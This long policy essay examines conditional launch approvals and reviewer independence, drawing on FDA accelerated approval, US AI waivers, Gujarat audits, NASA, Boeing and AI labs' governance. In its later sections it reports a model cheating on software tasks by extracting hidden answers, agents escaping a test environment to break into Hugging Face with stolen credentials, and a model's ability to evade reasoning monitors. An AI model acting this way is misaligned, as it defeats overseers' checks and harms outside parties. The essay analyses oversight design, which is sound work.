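The best-documented conditional passes are the FDA's "accelerated approvals". Since 1992, the agency has approved some drugs for serious diseases based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or feel better, and it usually sells the drug in the meantime. The FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails.

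*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that the FDA had granted 278 accelerated approvals by the end of 2021. Companies still had confirmatory trials to finish for 104 of them. For 35 of the 104, at least one trial was past its original completion date, and four approvals had trials between five and nearly 12 years late. From 2018 to 2021, the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on the drugs with overdue trials.

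The figure of 35 in 104 understates how often companies miss their dates, because a count of unfinished trials leaves out those that finished late. The medical news site HCPLive describes a study, with data up to September 2021, that counted both. A little over half of the trials were late (46% of those for cancer drugs and 93% of those for other drugs). Among the late trials still unfinished, the median delay was 1.8 years.

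Most accelerated approvals for cancer drugs do eventually reach a final verdict, which is a better record than the worst cases suggest. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) followed 166 of these approvals from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, about four in five had been resolved, with 102 converted to full approval and 30 withdrawn. The other 34 were still open.

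But patients tended to wait longest for an answer about the drugs with the weakest case. Drugs whose first trials had shown little benefit took a median of 3.8 years to reach full approval, against 2.4 years for the others. Drugs that carried a black-box warning from the start took 4.6 years, against 2.9. The 30 withdrawn uses had stayed on the market for a median of 3.8 years, while the successful ones took 3.1 years to confirm. Part of the explanation is innocent, because trials detect large benefits sooner than small ones. Still, a panel that assumes an 80% chance of completion for every condition will probably be too optimistic about the conditions that matter most.

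The strongest lesson for gate design is that follow-up work should start before approval. Drugs whose confirmatory trial was already under way at initial approval reached full approval in a median of 2.8 years, compared with 5.6 years for the rest. Some of this gap exists because a trial that starts earlier also ends earlier, and companies with good drugs may be readier to start. But the shorter wait benefits patients taking an unproven drug, whatever the cause.

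Congress acted on similar findings in December 2022. It let the FDA require confirmatory trials to be "underway prior to approval, or within a specified time period" afterwards. Companies must also now report their progress every six months, according to the regulatory affairs society RAPS. AJMC (2025) describes the new rule as a requirement to start the trial before approval, but the wording Tibau and colleagues quote also lets the FDA accept a later start.

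Little evidence has appeared since then. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* reports the status, as of January 2024, of 52 accelerated approvals of drugs that the FDA had singled out as especially promising.

| Confirmatory study, January 2024 | Number of approvals |
|---|---|
| Completed, and accepted by the FDA | 26 |
| Final report submitted | 1 |
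| Running on schedule | 7 |
| Running late | 5 |
| Not started | 7 |
| Company released from the duty | 6 |

A quarter of the approvals behind the seven unstarted studies were about nine months old or less, so the FDA must have granted at least one of them after the new law passed. The law permits this, and January 2024 was too early to judge the law's effect. The six releases are more informative because they show that a conditional pass can become permanent without anyone meeting the condition, sometimes for good reasons. The FDA dropped these requirements because the study was no longer feasible or would no longer produce useful data.

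The FDA enforces its conditions with a law, a public database and the power to take a drug off the market. A review panel inside a company usually has none of these, so the FDA's record with drugs is probably close to the best that conditional passes can achieve.

### Security authorisations and AI waivers

US government agencies routinely use conditional passes in computer security. Before an agency runs an information system, a senior official has to authorise it and accept the remaining risk. The official may do this before known weaknesses are fixed, as long as a "plan of action and milestones" lists them and the dates for fixing them. This is sensible for minor faults, since almost every large system has some. But if a deadline passes without a fix, the system keeps running unless an official decides to switch it off, and by then the agency may need it to pay pensions or process claims.

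Agencies must review their AI tools separately from this security process. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Memorandum M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI, meaning tools whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Among other things, agencies must test such a tool before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it, and give people a way to appeal. They had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the tool.

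An agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement, but only after deciding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days, and must certify every year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary or state that it has no waivers. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) repeats that agencies must provide information on the waivers they grant. These are good rules for an exception because they require the officer to revisit it every year, which a promise alone does not.

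Few agencies have used waivers. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters contacted 28 agencies just after the deadline and found that most did not mention waivers in their lists of AI tools. The one active waiver the article describes, at the Department of Energy, excuses a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, although the department does not class the tool as high-impact.

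The same lists count only one waiver, but they also show unmet requirements that no waiver covered. NASA told the reporters that its single high-impact tool had the proper guardrails, yet its entry showed that the independent review was incomplete and the monitoring rules were still in development. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact tool had not met all the requirements. In effect, both tools had conditional passes, though nobody had labelled them that way. The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency also reclassified some tools as not high-impact, so the rules no longer applied to them.

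The deadline did stop some tools. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which had 90 high-impact uses in operation, retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements.

### The proposed ban

Under the proposed ban, a panel reviewing a high-risk system could only pass it, hold it or refuse it. A pass would mean that the team had met every requirement for that release and that somebody had checked. The company with 120 hours of testing would get a hold.

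The ban would still allow work after launch, since every system needs monitoring and repairs. The panel would ask of each unfinished item, "If nobody ever did this, would we still approve the launch?" If so, the item can go on a list of later work; otherwise, the panel has to hold the launch. Low-risk products could keep Cooper and Zhao's "Conditional Go", because failures in these products do little damage and are soon noticed.

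OpenAI already has a similar rule on paper. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European rules, the company does not deploy a model whose residual risk is above acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk sufficiently. Promised safeguards would not meet that wording. The company must also record why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might undermine that judgement. Every pass would benefit from such a record, so the next reviewer knows when to look again. But OpenAI still decides what level of risk is acceptable, so a panel under pressure could accept more risk and never need a conditional pass.

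### Would panels simply pass more systems?

Banning conditional passes doesn't remove the pressure that produced them. A panel that can no longer approve a launch on the condition that testing is finished later may approve it unconditionally, and then the testing is no longer required.

Suppose panels would give conditional passes to 30 launches, 10 of which have a serious flaw that the missing work would reveal and lead teams to repair. If teams complete the work half the time, five flaws remain for good. If a ban leads panels to hold 20 of the launches and pass the other 10 outright, without regard to which systems are flawed, about 3.3 flaws get through on average, so the ban helps. If they hold only 10 and pass 20, about 6.7 get through and the ban does harm. In general, the ban leaves fewer lasting flaws only if the share of launches that become full passes is smaller than the share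 of conditions that teams would never have met.

This test is hard to pass for cancer drugs. About four in five of those approvals eventually reached a verdict, so a ban that turned even a third of them into full approvals would leave more drugs permanently unproven than conditional approval did. This calculation leaves out the years in which patients took unproven drugs while they waited, which count in favour of the ban. It also depends on an unusually powerful enforcer. A ban could help much more in a company where teams complete only half of their promised work.

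Gate design can limit the number of full passes. Suppose the company fixes the list of required tests before the results arrive and gives any untested item the lowest score. If the list requires 200 hours of testing and the testers did 120, the panel can give a full pass only by falsely recording 200. People are more reluctant to sign a false statement than an optimistic one, and an outsider can check the false one against the testers' logs. NASA's AI entry shows that a general assurance can still appear alongside an incomplete review, but anyone could see the discrepancy because the list had a separate field for the review. Without fixed requirements and a separate entry for each, a ban would probably do little except change what the verdicts are called.

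### What waiting costs

Accelerated approval exists because patients can die while waiting for a drug. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) studied about 179,000 Medicare patients who received cancer drugs that the FDA had approved in this way between 2012 and 2020. They estimated that early access gave these patients a total of about 76,000 more years of life than waiting for full approval would have. A strict ban on conditional approvals would have prevented that gain.

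Three approvals, two for lung cancer and one for melanoma, produced 68% of the gains. Fewer than half of the patients received a drug for a use shown to lengthen life, and 17% received one for a use that was later withdrawn. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. These estimates are approximate because they rest on a model that extends trial results to ordinary patients. They still show that a conditional pass can be worth giving, and they are the best evidence against banning such passes everywhere.

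A cancer patient with few other options has good reason to accept an unproven drug, since she gets the benefit if it works and bears most of the harm if it doesn't. But when an AI system helps somebody attack a hospital's computers, most of the victims never agreed to the risk. A confirmatory drug trial also takes years, whereas the missing work before an AI launch may take days or weeks. Holding the launch for work that short delays it only briefly, and if the work will take much longer, a conditional pass exposes people to the risk for all that time.

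Delaying an AI launch can still do harm. A model that finds software flaws helps the people who fix them as well as those who exploit them, so holding it back may leave known kinds of weakness open for longer. A panel should weigh that harm when it decides how much evidence to require. Once it has decided, it gains nothing by accepting less and calling the missing evidence a condition.

### Evidence that exists only after release

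No laboratory test can fully show how millions of people will use a system. Because some evidence comes only from use, it seems that a panel that needs all the evidence before passing a system could never pass one.

Staged release avoids this problem if every stage has its own full gate. The panel first decides whether the evidence justifies releasing the system to, say, 50 organisations. If it does, the panel gives a full pass for those 50, and the software blocks access for everyone else. At a second review, the panel uses evidence from that release to decide whether to expand access, keep it at 50, or withdraw the system. If the second review never takes place, the system stays limited to those 50 organisations, whereas a missed follow-up to a conditional pass would leave it available to everyone.

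The M-25-21 rules for pilot programmes resemble a first stage. An agency may pilot a high-impact tool without meeting all the minimum requirements if the pilot is limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies it, and the agency lets people opt out where possible. But the memorandum sets no numerical limit on scale or duration, so an agency could run a large pilot for a long time.

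A small first stage can also provide weaker evidence than it seems to. If 2,000 people use a system without a serious failure, the usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate is three divided by the number of users. The true rate could therefore still be as high as about 0.15% per person, which would mean up to 15,000 failures among 10 million people. The first users are not typical either. A company that begins with vetted security firms learns how the system behaves when trusted people use it, but little about what criminals will do with it. So the second gate needs its own attack tests as well as a first stage with no serious failures.

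A staged release can turn into a series of conditional passes. If the company announces every stage's date at the start, reviewers face a fixed launch date each time, and those who approved the first stage may be reluctant to stop the second. The 2022 drug law suggests one safeguard, which is to have measurement running before the release. A company that says it will learn from use should show, before the first stage, that its monitoring works, that somebody reads the alerts, and that the results will reach the panel before it votes again.

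### OpenAI's "alternative deployment conditions"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company's safety panel respond to insufficient safeguards by recommending more or better ones, or "alternative deployment conditions" that would sufficiently minimise the risk. For example, if the panel says that a model is too dangerous for the public but safe enough for 50 vetted laboratories, and the company releases it only to them, the panel has given a full pass to a narrower launch rather than a conditional pass. Launching on a promise to add the safeguards later would break the framework's rule for models at the High level.

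Two details make the option easier to misuse. The panel is supposed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk, which pushes it towards conditions rather than a plain hold. The framework also gives gradual release to wider groups as an example of a safeguard, and gradual release with careful monitoring as an example of how to assess that safeguard. A panel that followed the example literally would find out whether the safeguard worked by exposing people to the risk. It would be better to finish the attack tests and monitoring checks before each group gets access.

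### The staged release of Astra

In the weeks before it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI imposed something close to a hold by delaying parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards against cyberattacks. It announced on 1 September that the safeguards were sufficient. The delay came before general release, when the company still had the most reason to finish the work.

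OpenAI then released the model in stages. According to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak security programme got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow "in the coming days". The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that business customers could not use it until their administrators switched it on.

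A few days are enough to find a broken monitor or a flood of false alarms, but hardly enough to notice a patient attacker. According to OpenAI, its leaders made a single finding for the whole public launch, so the verdict did not depend on what happened in the first few days. That makes the launch a full pass with a gradual rollout, rather than a conditional pass or a staged release with a gate at each stage.

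The limits on hacking are more substantial. The ordinary version of Astra completed 2.4% of test tasks that asked it to write a working demonstration of an attack. With the Daybreak Blue setting, meant for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. Members get the ordinary version by default unless they turn on extra account security. The limit isn't perfect. Without the further filters that back it up, the model refused only 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. Even so, OpenAI measured the restriction's effect, which provides more evidence than a promise to prevent misuse would.

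On launch day, OpenAI was still investigating Astra's ability to evade the systems that read its reasoning. The new monitor also cannot link some developers' requests together, so it cannot automatically pause a conversation for them. Harm can also happen before the monitor steps in. OpenAI did not require solutions to these problems before release, so the ban would not have stopped the launch. It would only have required the panel to say whether it would approve Astra even if the problems were never solved. OpenAI's public explanation implies that the panel would, because the company relies mainly on the model's good behaviour and treats monitoring as a second layer.

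The ban would matter more for OpenAI's next step, which was to give more security teams access to Daybreak Blue. The Next Web reported that this expansion would come within weeks. Each expansion gives more people a tool that can write working attacks, and the company's stated criteria, such as "more precise safeguards" and stronger verification, contain no figures. Under the Preparedness Framework, a significant change in how a model is deployed needs a new review only if the existing safety reports no longer reasonably apply. A rule of one full gate per stage would require the panel to reach a new verdict before every expansion, using evidence from the previous group and a new round of attacks.

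## Who sits on the panel and who can overrule it

A rule such as "one full gate for every stage" works only if the people applying it can say no without risking their pay or their jobs. If all five members of a panel report to the executive who wants the launch, they know he decides their bonuses, even if they score the tests privately and refuse every conditional pass. Calling the panel independent, as companies often do, doesn't settle the problem, because a reviewer may be free of financial pressure but still depend on the company for information. For example, an outside professor with no salary at stake may see only a slide deck. An employee who has read every log knows much more, but she may lose her job for objecting.

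### Six things to check

| Question about a panel member | Weak answer | Stronger answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints her? | The executive who wants the launch | The board or an outside body |
| Who pays her? | The product's budget | A separate fund, whatever her verdict |
| Who can remove her? | The same executive, at any time | Only the board, for stated reasons |
| Whom does she report to? | Product managers | Somebody with no launch target |
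| What may she see? | The team's summary | The raw results, the model and the testers |
| What does her objection do? | It goes into the minutes | It stops the launch until a named person lifts it |

The chance that a panel member stops an unsafe system is roughly the chance that she sees the flaw, times the chance that she objects once she has seen it, times the chance that her objection stands. Access affects whether she sees the flaw. Appointment, pay, removal and reporting lines affect whether she is willing to object, and blocking power affects whether her objection stands.

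Independence on its own can achieve little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an employee with a veto sees 90% of serious flaws, objects to half of those she sees because she fears for her career, and gets her way 90% of the time. She stops about 41% of unsafe systems. An outside adviser objects to 90% of the flaws she sees, but she sees only 40% of them and the company takes her advice half the time, so she stops 18%. With the employee's access, the adviser would stop 41%, and with the veto as well, 73%. The example ignores the safe systems that each of them would wrongly stop.

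### The auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay a reviewer comes from factory audits in Gujarat, India. A 1996 scheme required yearly environmental audits of plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant chose its own auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it, so an auditor who reported high pollution readings could expect to lose the client.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The 240 control plants went on choosing and paying their auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool, at a fixed fee high enough to cover real measurements. Independent engineers then repeated the auditors'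 readings at a random sample of these plants. In the second year, the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to how accurate their readings were.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the standard for particulates (soot and dust), but according to repeat measurements, 59% did. If every plant they reported did break the standard, they passed about 88% of the violators and all of the compliant plants. That makes the ratio used earlier to define a formality, P(pass | safe) / P(pass | unsafe), about 1.13.

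Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. If false passes for particulates fell by that much and compliant plants still passed, the ratio would rise to about 5.7. The reform did not work by finding more honest people, since many auditors worked in both groups, and the same firms that reported honestly on their assigned plants kept misreporting readings for the plants that paid them.

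Plants with assigned auditors also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. The regulator rarely punished small violations but could shut down a plant for an extreme one, so the dirtiest plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report.

Because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, nobody can say how much each contributed. The higher fee alone may have helped, since some auditors had been charging less than a proper audit cost. Checking more often seems to do little by itself. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four economists, reports an experiment in which Gujarat's regulator made many more inspections, mostly at plants chosen at random, and average emissions barely changed.

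The experiment is at most indirect evidence about a review panel inside an AI company. Gujarat's auditors measured a physical quantity that someone else could measure again the next week. A panel judges residual risk, which no instrument can measure, and it may learn only years later that it was wrong. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many competing auditors, whereas few AI companies build frontier models and few groups can test them. Finally, the auditors reported to a regulator with the legal power to close a plant, and never had to decide themselves whether one should open.

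The lesson therefore applies best to the tests that inform the panel's decision. A company could let its board choose which outside group tests a model, pay that group from a fund the product team does not control, and have a second group rerun a random fifth of the tests. Getting the panel to act on honest results is a separate problem, for which spaceflight and aviation offer more useful lessons.

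### NASA's technical authority

After the loss of Columbia, the accident investigators recommended that NASA create an engineering authority that was responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and was the only body that could waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that the shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority's powers would have covered both Mulloy's waivers and the relabelling of the lost foam.

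At NASA, engineers, safety specialists and medical staff hold "technical authority" separately from the managers who run a programme, and the programme does not fund them. NASA first ran this authority through its chief engineer at headquarters, then moved much of it to its field centres. If the two sides disagree, either can take the dispute up its own chain of command, as far as NASA's administrator. Under NASA's rules, when a risk is to human life, the technical authority must concur, the people who will bear the risk must consent, and the programme's manager must accept it. An AI launch has no equivalent of the astronauts' consent, because most of the people a serious failure would harm never hear about the meeting that decides on the launch.

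The first serious test came in June 2006, before the shuttle's second flight since Columbia. Foam covering some brackets on the fuel tank could still break off. Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, and Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, both recommended waiting for a redesign. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them. He reasoned that the crew could shelter in the space station if debris damaged the shuttle. He also thought a delay would add schedule pressure later, because NASA had to finish the station before retiring the shuttle in 2010. O'Connor and Scolese accepted that the crew could shelter in the station and did not appeal. The shuttle flew safely in July.

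One safe flight does not prove Griffin right. But unlike Aldrich and Moore before the Challenger launch, he heard the objection from the people who held it, gave his reasons in public, and accepted the blame if he was wrong. The technical authority left the decision with him but made sure he knew of the objection when he made it.

### Boeing's own employees as certifiers

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when a reviewer acts in the regulator's name but works for the manufacturer. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

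The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated parts of its certification work to engineers employed by manufacturers. The FAA used to appoint these engineers itself and deal with them directly. Under a system Boeing adopted in 2009, the company selected its own "authorised representatives", who reported to Boeing managers while acting for the FAA. They had excellent access inside the company, but Boeing paid them and could promote or dismiss them, and they dealt with the FAA through Boeing.

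*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by US House investigators, cites an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of the authorised representatives who answered had perceived undue pressure and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it. The report also describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the outcome catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing did not give the FAA the test result, although some of its authorised representatives knew about it.

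Moving every decision back to the regulator would not have fully solved the problem. The House investigators also found cases where FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the FAA's own engineers, including one about protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris. Those engineers worked for the government, but their managers still overruled them to keep Boeing happy.

Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the people a manufacturer picks for this work, and they may talk to the FAA directly. The law makes it an offence for the company to interfere with them, and limits how much work on new and safety-critical features the FAA can delegate until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions. It also bars rewarding FAA staff for meeting certification deadlines.

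These reforms deal with appointment, reporting and interference, but Boeing still pays the unit's salaries. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the same law reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit and made retaliation harder, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and through the rankings that determine who is laid off first. An AI company could face the same problem if it gives its safety reviewers a new reporting line but lets the same people keep control of their bonuses and shares.

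### Who decides at OpenAI

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group. Members serve one-year terms, and leadership can reappoint them. The chair makes the group's final decisions, so a majority of the members may not be able to outvote the chair. Leadership also makes the final launch decision and accepts any residual risk.

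The framework also prevents the group from blocking a launch by delay. Leadership can decide without the group's participation, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The reason is sensible, since a panel that could stop a launch by declining to meet would have a veto it never had to justify. But the rule goes further than it needs to, because the company could have required a verdict before every launch and set a deadline for it.

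A reviewer could delay a launch without fearing for her seat if nobody could remove her during her one-year term. The framework contains no such protection, and she needs leadership's approval to stay on. A member who has delayed two launches by November may worry that she won't be reappointed.

The board is the main check on leadership. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Together with the power to delay a release, these powers let people who do not report to the chief executive block a launch. According to OpenAI, both bodies reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a 2024 model. But if the committee does nothing, the launch goes ahead, and the committee can act in time only if somebody tells it what the panel recommended. The directors who learned about the GPT-4 test in India from an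 employee in a hallway had the authority to intervene, but nobody had told them about the test before then.

Two smaller provisions let employees request a summary of the test results and the panel's recommendation, excluding highly sensitive details, and report suspected violations of the framework. Leadership will find it harder to overrule the panel quietly if several hundred people can find out that it advised a hold.

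Outside experts have no guaranteed place. The group "may opt to" get an independent opinion, and OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise makes outside input optional. For European purposes, that document gives oversight to the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, but it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for how deployment decisions work.

A panel also depends on the staff who prepare its evidence. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July. OpenAI says the team still exists. If the staff had moved into product groups, the panel would have the same formal powers, but its evidence would come from people with launch targets.

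### Who decides at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that applied until February 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, jointly decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Requiring two people to agree is a stronger check than requiring one person to listen to advice, provided that the second person is secure enough to refuse. In 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer. As a co-founder, he is hard to intimidate, but he also owns a large stake in the company whose launches he reviews.

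The Trust's trustees hold no shares in Anthropic, and their main power is to elect directors, eventually a majority of the board. They can therefore replace the people who oversee the chief executive. That threat is powerful, but carrying it out would be too slow and drastic to settle a dispute over an imminent launch.

The Trust gained a more practical power in April 2026, when version 3.2 of the policy authorised it to request an outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which assess the risks of the company's deployed models (Anthropic, 2026). The Trust must also approve the reviewers Anthropic selects, and the company must brief it regularly. This separates the appointment of a reviewer from the people who want the launch, much as Gujarat's researchers did, though Anthropic still proposes the names. The reviewers have no vote on a launch, so their influence depends on whether the board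 acts on what they write. Now that Anthropic has weakened its own commitment to pause, the value of the whole arrangement also depends on the board's response.

At Google DeepMind, the Launch Review forum approves releases, so the people who review a model also decide whether to release it. Google has published less than OpenAI about who these people are and how it chooses them. Under version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's own governance bodies judge a safety case, and the 2025 version named three internal councils as examples of such bodies. This doesn't make the reviews bad, but readers can check less about Google's forum than about OpenAI's advisers, whom the chief executive appoints himself.

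| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Safety Advisory Group, which leadership appoints | Responsible Scaling Officer and staff | Launch Review forum and internal councils |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the officer together, under the rules before version 3.0 | Launch Review forum |
| Who can intervene | The board and its safety committee | The board, whose directors the Trust helps to choose | Google's management |
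| Formal role for outsiders | Optional opinions and tests | The Trust can request reviews and approves the reviewers | None with a vote |

At all three companies, the people who make the final launch decision have a large interest in launching. This is normal in business and doesn't by itself make a gate a formality, but the quality of the verdict depends heavily on what those people are required to hear, and from whom, before they decide.

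### Outside evaluators and their terms

Outside groups have tested OpenAI's models before release since GPT-4. OpenAI gives them early checkpoints and lets them use their own methods. They do not report to a product manager, and they have often found things that the company missed or preferred not to emphasise. But OpenAI decides whether they get access, when they start and what they see.

The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows the value and limits of outside evaluation. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, and the model's raw written reasoning. METR found that the model cheated on its software tasks more often than any public model it had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. It cheated so often that METR's measurement of its ability depended heavily on how the cheating was counted.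 METR (2026) published these findings, but it had worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. Outside readers therefore can't tell whether other findings were withheld.

Pressure for better access grew after the attack on Hugging Face that summer. Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and in September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. That month OpenAI also published principles for independent evaluation. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include time for the company to fix a problem before the evaluator publishes it. This delay is standard practice for security flaws, since early publication helps attackers, but it becomes a problem if the model launches before the finding is published.

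On 16 November OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in enough detail to apply the six questions to them.

Transluce chooses its staff, but OpenAI must approve them and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The staff report to Transluce, and OpenAI doesn't pay them, though it covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. For six weeks from early December, they can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected tests, many transcripts and documents from safety cases. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what it received. Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public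 information, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. The board's Safety and Security Committee receives an unredacted version, and Transluce can also take disputes to the committee.

That last provision may be the most valuable, because it gives the directors information that does not pass through the chief executive. But Transluce has no vote on a launch. It can warn the committee beforehand and embarrass the company afterwards, but only others can stop the launch.

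Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls placed on them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

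In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said this access fell well short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

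OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the access over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. But the rule about unapproved employees applies to the people an evaluator most needs to meet, those who have seen a problem and do not want their managers to know they mentioned it. Some caution is still reasonable, because an outsider with full access to a frontier developer's systems is a security risk, and a casual remark may be wrong.

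### Government testers and the European code

Government testers do not depend on a developer for their salaries. The UK's AI Security Institute found the attacks on outside targets in Astra's hacking exercise, described earlier, and published the figures. But the institute and its American counterpart began by testing models under voluntary agreements, and neither had the power to stop a release. The developer supplied the model and set the launch date, so government testers could be as short of time as any others.

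The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further. The European Commission published it in July 2025 to set out how developers can comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. For models that pose a systemic risk, the code normally requires qualified independent evaluators from outside the company, with adequate access, information and time. A developer can do without them if the model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched publicly for a qualified evaluator and found none. Signatories must also assign responsibility for overseeing risk, managing it, and checking that the management works.

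This makes outside testing an expectation, which is stricter than OpenAI's own wording that the company "may" seek outside input. But the developer still picks the evaluator and usually pays it, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The evaluators only advise, and the Commission does not approve models before launch. It can demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model already on the market, and fine a developer that refuses. As with a conditional pass, the regulator would then have to take away a product that people already use.

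### The dismissals of October 2026

Outside evaluators learn much of what they need to know from employees, so their work depends partly on how the company treats employees who talk. In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers with stolen credentials. The company had not been monitoring the model responsible because, as Constantin reported, it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

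At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who made this public on 8 October in a letter to the company's safety oversight groups. According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Korbak said the company told him it had dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

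OpenAI said a "thorough investigation" found that the fired safety researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The company said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and that its work requires a high degree of trust. It did not say publicly what information was involved.

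Outsiders cannot check either account, and the two do not entirely contradict each other. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR and still have told it something he was not allowed to share. A developer has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, since a leak about a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. The company may also have applied a vague rule strictly to people who had become inconvenient. Chan describes the three as researchers, not as members of the Safety Advisory Group, so this is not a case of a panel member losing a seat over a verdict.

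Even if OpenAI's version is correct, the episode makes candour riskier. The three wrote that they feared the company's messages about their departure had chilled open disagreement. In the earlier model of a reviewer's choice, a colleague's dismissal raises D, what a reviewer personally stands to lose by ordering a hold, for everyone who cannot tell what the colleague did wrong. Employees who know that the offence was sending a particular file can avoid sending one, but if they know only that it had something to do with how the colleague talked to an evaluator, they can be safe only by saying less.

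A company can make it safer for staff to raise concerns without giving up its secrets. It can write down in advance what staff may share with an approved evaluator, and give them a channel for sending anything to the board's committee. It can also require that committee, or another body with no stake in the launch, to approve any decision to dismiss someone who contributes to a deployment review. This extra step would delay a justified dismissal by a few days.

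### The case against outsiders

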